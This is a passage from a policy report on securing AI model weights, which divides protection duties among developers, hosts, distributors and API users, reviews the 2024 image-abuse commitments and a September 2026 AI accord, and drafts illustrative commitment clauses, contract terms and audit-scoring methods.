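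A small host can't keep out a foreign intelligence service with any reasonable amount of spending. Equal duty and the holder rule would both require it to do so anyway, and it would probably either claim a security level it hasn't reached or leave the business. A flow-down clause would only put the same impossible requirement into a contract. The sensible approach is to make the developer responsible for not placing weights that an intelligence service would target with a small host.

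This harms competition. Suppose the necessary controls cost every host $3 million a year. That is 0.3 per cent of revenue for a host that earns $1 billion and 30 per cent for one that earns $10 million. Cobbe and colleagues already see AI supply chains consolidating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and strict rules would give developers another reason to use those companies. Consolidation is also a security risk, because more weights then depend on the same software and staff.

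Heim and colleagues expect their proposals to have a limited effect on competition, because the rules would apply only to providers that can support AI on a very large scale and to customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. They say this effect needs broader analysis, however. A similar limit would work for weights. Few small hosts need to store the most dangerous closed models, and most could continue to run published and custom models under much lighter obligations. A small host that wants to serve a frontier model could rent secured machines from a larger company, though it would lose some independence.

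### Weak developers and companies that change position

A developer can flow security obligations down to a cloud platform only if it has the bargaining power to insist on them. Cobbe and colleagues explain bargaining power by dependence. A cloud company with many customers depends little on any one of them, but a customer may be unable to operate without the cloud company. When Cobbe and colleagues wrote in 2023, even OpenAI ran exclusively on Microsoft's cloud. A start-up with a valuable closed model may have to accept standard terms that allow no inspections and cap the platform's liability at a few months' fees.

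The developer-only rule is even harsher on the start-up, which would be responsible for a platform it can't inspect or afford to leave. The holder rule helps it most, because the platform would have a legal duty to guard the copy, even for its smallest customer. Independent audits can also help, since a platform can pay for one audit and show the result to every customer. A developer without leverage over the platform can also keep the decryption key itself, though it must still trust the platform's hardware.

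A developer with more bargaining power than the host can misuse the same contract. It might demand that a small host accept unlimited liability for a theft, which looks strict but protects nobody if the host would go bankrupt. A regulator that accepts flow-down should look at the controls the host has agreed to and give little weight to the indemnity.

Companies also change position in the supply chain. A platform may train its first model, or an API-only user may persuade a developer to install a model on the user's premises. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) notes that several companies already work at more than one stage of the chain, and that companies at different stages can have similar powers. For example, a sharing site that lets visitors run models on its servers can monitor that use much as an application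 developer can.

An equal duty still applies after such changes because it does not depend on a company's position in the supply chain. The developer-only rule does not cover a company that buys a model or installs someone else's. The holder rule covers that company once it has the weights, but this can be too late, because RAND expects its SL3 controls to take an organisation six to 12 months to introduce. A host whose duty began on the day the weights arrived could spend most of its first year without those controls. The duty should therefore begin before delivery, and the developer should withhold the weights until the host has shown that the controls are working.

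### Published weights

None of the five rules should require anyone to keep published weights secret. The developer-only rule is especially weak for published weights because the developer can't cut off access to them, as it can with a closed model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. Khawam thinks export controls can still help after weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

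The remaining duties have to be divided among several companies. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) reaches this conclusion for open models because so many organisations develop and deploy them. Srikumar and colleagues, writing for the same organisation after its workshop with GitHub, list fifteen measures and name a main actor for each, sometimes with supporting actors. To limit sexual images made without the subject's consent, for example, the original developer can screen its training data, those who adapt the model can add filters, hosting sites can remove models built to make such images, and applications can detect the images and let users report them.

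These measures address misuse, not theft or tampering, but responsibility for integrity is divided in the same way. The publisher signs the release, the distributor keeps it unaltered, and the company that runs it checks the signature. The cheapest-avoider rule leads to the same division, since each company has the lowest cost at its own step. Srikumar and colleagues warn that responsibility can be overlooked in a chain this complex, and that smaller organisations may lack the resources for some safety measures. Checking a signature, however, is one of the cheaper measures.

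If a thief posts a closed model's weights where anyone can download them, the hosts' duty of confidentiality should end, because guarding the other three copies no longer keeps the weights secret. Guarding those copies still matters if the thief keeps the file private, because a second thief may be more dangerous than the first.

### A division by task

The rules conflict less when they assign responsibility for each task instead of for a whole company. The best rule for guarding copies of the weights is that whoever holds a copy is responsible for securing it, while the developer should be responsible for the decisions that only it can make. Contracts can fill in the details.

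| Task | Accountable company |
|---|---|
| Decide who receives a closed copy, and keep a list of all copies | Developer |
| Tell each host what security level the model needs | Developer |
| Guard a closed copy | The company that controls the machines and can get the copy decrypted |
| Follow flaws in software that several sites share, and warn every site | Developer |
| Report a theft to the developer | The company whose site the thief entered |
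| Warn the other hosts of a theft | Developer |
| Protect access keys | The company that uses them |
| Sign a public release | Publisher |
| Keep public files unaltered | Distributor |
| Check a public file before and during use | The company that runs it |

When one company owns the machines and another holds the keys, they should divide the work of protecting the copy of the model weights into tasks and make one company responsible for each.

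Most of these tasks can be left to contracts. But legislators should directly require any company holding a copy of a closed model's weights to protect it, because a developer with little bargaining power can't impose that duty on a host, and a host's failure can harm people outside the contract. Legislators can spare most small firms by exempting closed models that are less capable than the best model with published weights, as the European code already does for its signatories.

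## Writing a commitment and checking that it is met

A drafter who wants to replace the 2023 pledge can learn from two later sets of voluntary commitments. In 2024 the White House announced commitments to combat sexual images made or shared without consent. These varied by company, but there was almost no way to check that the companies met them. In September 2026 six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that includes audits and board oversight, but its text is the same for every company and does not cover model weights.

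### The 2024 commitments on sexual images

The White House's *A Call to Action to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2024) named payment processors, app stores, cloud providers and search engines among the industries that could help. They can act at different points. The 19th (2024) reported that search engines can suppress results for apps that make abusive sexual images, and that payment processors can refuse to serve those apps.

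The White House (2024) announced the companies' responses that September. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to source their training data responsibly, to test their models repeatedly for abusive output and, "when appropriate", to remove nude images from training data. Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages for others to use, made only the first promise. Cash App and Square, which handle payments, promised to participate more in industry groups that share signs of sexual extortion. A weight-security commitment should likewise include only those obligations for API-only users that they are able to meet.

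Wang and colleagues cite these commitments as a precedent for tailoring duties, and give Meta and Microsoft as examples. The text only partly supports this, because parts of both companies' entries report existing work and promise nothing that the company could later fail to do. Meta writes that it "continues to prohibit" the promotion of such services and that it had removed about 63,000 Instagram accounts. Much of Microsoft's entry on its search engine also describes work already under way.

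Meta also trains generative models but did not join the developers' promises, so the announcement covers it only as a platform. A drafter who divides duties by role therefore has to make each company sign the commitments for every role it has. The May request named cloud providers, but the September announcement contains no commitment specific to them.

Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models, signed a separate set of common principles on the same subject. According to NNEDV, an American network against domestic violence, the other signatories included TikTok and the dating app Bumble.

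### The September 2026 accord

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord of 29 September 2026. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had the idea and circulated the draft, so a signatory largely designed the commitment.

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) between them quote nearly all of the text. It asks each company for four layers of control:

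1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

None of the quoted text mentions weights, theft or hosting. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models in the area of cybersecurity and ensure that the models don't hack into other systems. Preventing theft is a different problem, because a stolen model could work exactly as its developer intended when a thief uses it.

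The accord doesn't distinguish roles either. It applies to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". Read literally, the word "and" excludes platforms that only deploy other companies' models. Stan reports that Microsoft and Amazon, two major hosts of other developers' closed models, attended the White House lunch but did not sign.

The accord's advantage over the earlier commitments is the checking. But National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it names no agency to supervise compliance, sets no penalties and doesn't specify what an auditor must test. It also originally had no deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They say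 only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date, so a company that missed it could say it had tried.

### Six drafting decisions

A commitment on weights can combine the 2024 division by role with the 2026 system of checks. The drafter has six things to decide:

1. **The position.** The clause should name the company's relation to a copy of the weights, such as host or distributor. A company with several positions signs several clauses.
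2. **The weights.** The clause should cover files that the public can't download, whoever trained them. The 2023 pledge instead compared each model with the signatory's own best one.
3. **The property.** The clause should require confidentiality, integrity or both.
4. **The attacker.** "Appropriately secure" lets each company choose its own standard. A named attacker, such as an organised criminal group or a dishonest administrator, gives an assessor something to test.
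5. **The evidence.** The clause or its schedule should state what the company must show, to whom and how often.
6. **The event that changes the duty.** Starting to train, agreeing to host or publishing a file can each make the old clause wrong, so the text has to deal with the change in advance.

### The 2023 commitment rewritten

The clauses below are illustrations. They are not tested legal text, and their deadlines are starting points for negotiation. All five rely on the same definitions:

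> If the public cannot download a model's weights, a closed copy is any form of them that would let a thief run the model or rebuild it much more cheaply. Backups, checkpoints, compressed versions and adapters count. The named attackers are those the schedule lists for each kind of model.

Under the first sentence, the duty of confidentiality ends once anyone can download the file, even if a thief put it online. The list of forms keeps a company from protecting the main file while overlooking a compressed version on a test machine.

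The schedule lets the drafter demand more for a frontier model than for a shop's custom chatbot. For closed frontier weights, it might list criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders as the attackers to defend against, which corresponds to RAND's SL3. It could require much less if an independent evaluator finds that published weights already match the model in every dangerous capability. The evaluator would not need to repeat the evaluation unless the company changed the model, since nobody can take published weights back.

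Illustration for a developer:

> From the first day of training, the company will protect every closed copy on its systems from the named attackers. It will keep a list of all closed copies of its models, wherever they are. It will send a copy to another company only after an independent assessor confirms that the recipient can resist the same attackers.

"From the first day of training" prevents disputes about which model was the company's most advanced on a given date. "Wherever they are" covers copies at hosts, which only the developer can count. The last sentence prevents a developer from delivering the weights first and asking about security later. The developer can still choose to publish the weights, because a weight-security clause is poorly suited to deciding whether a model is safe to release.

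Illustration for a host:

> The company will protect copies of other companies' closed weights from the named attackers, including its own staff, on every machine it owns, rents or administers. No one will be able to copy or decrypt the weights alone. If the hardware prevents staff from reading the weights, the company will keep the machines in the state the weights' owner approved and guard them against physical attack. The company will tell the owner within 24 hours of suspecting that someone has copied or altered a file.

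The phrase "other companies' closed copies" fills the largest gap in the 2023 pledge, which referred to intellectual property for the signatory's own business. "Owns, rents or administers" covers a host that rents its machines, as Fireworks did. The third sentence prevents a host that uses confidential computing from arguing that it has no obligations because it has no readable copy. Without the word "suspecting", a host could wait for proof of what an intruder took, which may take weeks to establish.

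Illustration for a distributor:

> The company will deliver each public file exactly as the publisher uploaded it. It will verify any publisher that uses an organisation's name, scan every upload, and keep file hashes in a record that an intruder in its main systems cannot change. When it withdraws a harmful file, it will post a notice with the file's hash. It accepts the host's clause for private files.

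This clause requires the distributor to deliver models faithfully, but not to promise that every model is safe, which no scan could establish. The notice requirement prevents the site from quietly deleting a bad file that companies are still running. The last sentence covers any unreleased models that the site stores.

Illustration for a firm running published weights:

> The company will check a published model's files against the publisher's signature or hash each time it loads the model. If the publisher provides neither, a named manager will decide whether to accept the files, and the company will check later copies against its own hash. If the company trains the model on private data, it will protect the new weights at least as well as that data.

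The words "each time it loads" cover tampering after the download. Naming a manager ensures that someone has decided to accept the risk before an unsigned model is used. Linking the altered weights to the data lets a hospital extend its existing standard for patient records.

Illustration for an API-only user:

> The company holds no copy of the closed models it uses by API. It will keep its access keys secret, give access only to named people and applications, and cancel an exposed key within an hour of learning of the exposure. It will not put a copy of a closed model on its own systems until it has signed and met the clause for companies that hold one.

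The first sentence replaces a meaningless promise with a factual claim that somebody can check. The last sentence covers cases such as a bank later persuading a developer to install a model on the bank's premises. It refers to the company's own systems, so it doesn't apply to fine-tuning on the developer's machines.

Under these clauses, Microsoft would sign as both a developer and a host, and Palantir would have to find out what it stores before it could sign.

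### Terms between a developer and its host

A public clause can be short if the contract behind it gives the details. There seems to be no published standard contract for hosting closed weights, but three existing sets of terms are close enough to borrow from. Article 28 of the GDPR lists what a contract with a data processor must contain. Article 30 of DORA does the same for banks' technology suppliers. The US Defense Department's clause 252.204-7012 covers contractors that handle sensitive defence information.

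The contract should begin with an inventory that lists each copy's location and form, where its key is kept and who is responsible for it. The parties need to agree on what counts as a copy. For example, the Defense Department's clause requires a contractor to keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days after an incident, and any image that contains decrypted weights belongs in the inventory too.

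The terms on access should specify which jobs require it, how the developer approves a new person and when the approval expires. They must also cover subcontractors. Under the GDPR, a processor needs the controller's authorisation before it hires another processor, and must bind that company to the same data-protection duties. The defence clause likewise requires contractors to include it in relevant subcontracts. A developer could use the same structure for the company that owns the host's data centre or repairs its machines.

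Audit rights are hard to agree on because a platform with hundreds of customers can't let each of them inspect its server rooms. Where a supplier supports a bank's critical functions, DORA gives the bank unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit, but lets the two agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers. For hosted weights, a sensible compromise is one independent audit a year, with a report that all the developers can read, and a separate right to inspect after a suspected theft. The contract should give the auditor access to logs and backups as well as policies.

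Deadlines for reporting incidents add up as a report passes from one company to the next. If a data-centre operator has 72 hours to tell the host, and the host has another 72 to tell the developer, the developer may hear of a theft six days after the operator discovered it. With 24 hours at each step, the delay is at most two days. A European cloud platform may have to warn the authorities within 24 hours, so if the contract allows longer, they could learn of the theft before the developer does. The first message need only identify the affected copy and give the developer someone to call.

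Even notice within 24 hours comes too late to stop the copying, but it gives the developer time to warn its other hosts, replace keys and prepare for misuse.

The GDPR requires a processor to delete or return personal data when the contract ends, as the controller chooses. A weight contract should similarly require the host to delete every item in the inventory and sign a statement of how and when it deleted each one. The same term should apply if the host goes bankrupt or a competitor buys it. Customers with private models on Hugging Face have a practical reason to want this term because NVIDIA plans to buy the site.

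The parties can agree on a fixed payment for each missed control, due even if nobody steals anything. For example, if the host must pay $100,000 for every unlisted copy of the weights that an audit finds, it has a reason to search its storage before any theft. American courts generally enforce such sums only if they are a reasonable estimate of the loss, so the parties should record how they arrived at the figure.

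### Evidence that doesn't help an attacker

Many companies prefer to describe their own compliance. Wang and colleagues praise a web page on which Anthropic lists its commitments beside what it has done about each, but add that the page doesn't establish whether Anthropic met their standard. Salesforce said it encouraged outsiders to report flaws, citing its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find them. It earned no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Stronger evidence requires a check by someone outside the company, or a machine record that the company can't easily change.

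| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | How the controls worked on the systems and dates the auditor tested | Anything outside the audit's scope, and later changes |
| Attestation records | That a machine reported approved software when it asked for a key | Copies elsewhere, and forged evidence if an attacker has the signing key |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | That the company has a working process for managing security risks | Whether its controls would stop a particular attacker |
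| SOC 2 report | An accountant's opinion on the design of controls, or on how they operated over several months | Suppliers that the report leaves out |
| Confidential report with a public summary | That an independent assessor reached a stated result | The details an outsider would need to check that result |

A developer should read the scope of a host's security certificate or audit report before its conclusion, because the scope may leave out the systems that hold the developer's model. A certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, might cover a company's offices and staff laptops but not the servers that hold the model. SOC 2 is an American type of audit report. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period. Either can exclude a supplier's controls, so a host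 could present a clean report that leaves out the data centre.

The accord's signatories will soon face similar questions about their auditors. Federal News Network's commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the accord needs rules for the profession, partly so that careless audit firms can't undercut careful ones. Auditors have an interest in rules that keep out cheaper competitors. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* instead argues that it is an advantage to let companies choose auditors who need no government licence.

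Letting companies choose their own auditors could work for weight security if the commitment specified the tests. An auditor might have to search storage for unlisted copies, trace a sample of logins to real people, and try to remove a dummy file as large as the model without setting off an alarm. An auditor who charged less and skipped the last test could not then claim to have done the same work. Without specified tests, auditors would probably undercut each other by checking less, because companies would have an incentive to hire whoever looked least closely.

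Precise wording also helps with enforcement. The Cato Institute notes that public commitments might allow the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to act against companies that break them. It would be difficult to prove that a company broke a commitment to keep weights in an "appropriately secure" environment, but easier if the company had said that no one person can decrypt them, because that claim is either true or false.

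A full audit report would help a thief, so it should go only to the developer and perhaps a regulator. The public summary can give the auditor's name, the dates, the kinds of system tested, the kind of attacker the controls should resist, and the number of unfixed problems. It should omit locations, staff names and details of those problems. Accountants already produce separate reports like these, and a company can publish a short SOC 3 report while restricting the SOC 2 report to customers and others who need it.

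California's SB 53 has a useful rule for companies that want to withhold more. A developer may redact its published framework to protect its security, but it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A regulator can later check whether the redaction protected a real defence or concealed that there was none.

The obligation itself should always be public. By August 2026 the US government had completed a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* explained that if the framework stayed private, companies left out of the government's briefing might not know whether to opt in. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. Customers and scorers would have similar difficulty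 judging a secret weight-security clause.

### Recording what does not apply

Wang and colleagues gave a company zero both when they found no documents and when the documents fell short. A scorer should keep those results apart, and should never turn "does not apply" into either a pass or a failure. Six entries are enough:

| Entry | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Met | The evidence shows that the company does what the clause requires |
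| Not met | The evidence shows that it does not |
| Insufficient evidence | The company has supplied something relevant that doesn't settle the matter |
| No evidence | The clause applies, but the scorer found nothing |
| Does not apply | A recorded fact puts the company outside the clause |
| Unclear whether it applies | Nobody has established what the company holds |

An entry of "does not apply" should require a written reason that includes the relevant fact, its source, its date and the event that would end the exemption. ISO/IEC 27001 similarly requires a company to justify leaving out any of the standard's listed controls. The bank's reason might be: "According to a signed statement of 1 March, no closed copy is on any system the bank administers. This exemption ends if the bank installs a model." For the host's clause, it would not be enough for a company to state that it doesn't develop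 frontier models, because a company can be a host without developing anything. Based on the information in the study, Palantir's entry for that clause would be "unclear whether it applies".

The final score should count only the clauses that apply and show how many are still unknown. For example, if three of ten clauses don't apply to a company, the score should cover the other seven. It might show that the company met four and failed one, and that the scorer found no evidence on two.

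| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Count "does not apply" as failure | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Count "does not apply" as a pass | 7 of 10, or 70% |
| Leave it out and count silence as failure | 4 of 7, or 57% |
| Leave it out and assume the best about silence | 6 of 7, or 86% |

The last two rows together give the accurate result, a range from 57 to 86 per cent. The company can narrow the range by giving an assessor evidence on the two missing requirements. A scorer who wants to encourage disclosure can still rank companies by the lower number, as long as the published table shows that the gap comes from undisclosed information and not from a known failure.

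The entries also need an expiry date. A company that truthfully reported holding no weights in March may be hosting a frontier model by June, so the scorer should ask again at least once a year and whenever the company announces a new hosting or training business.
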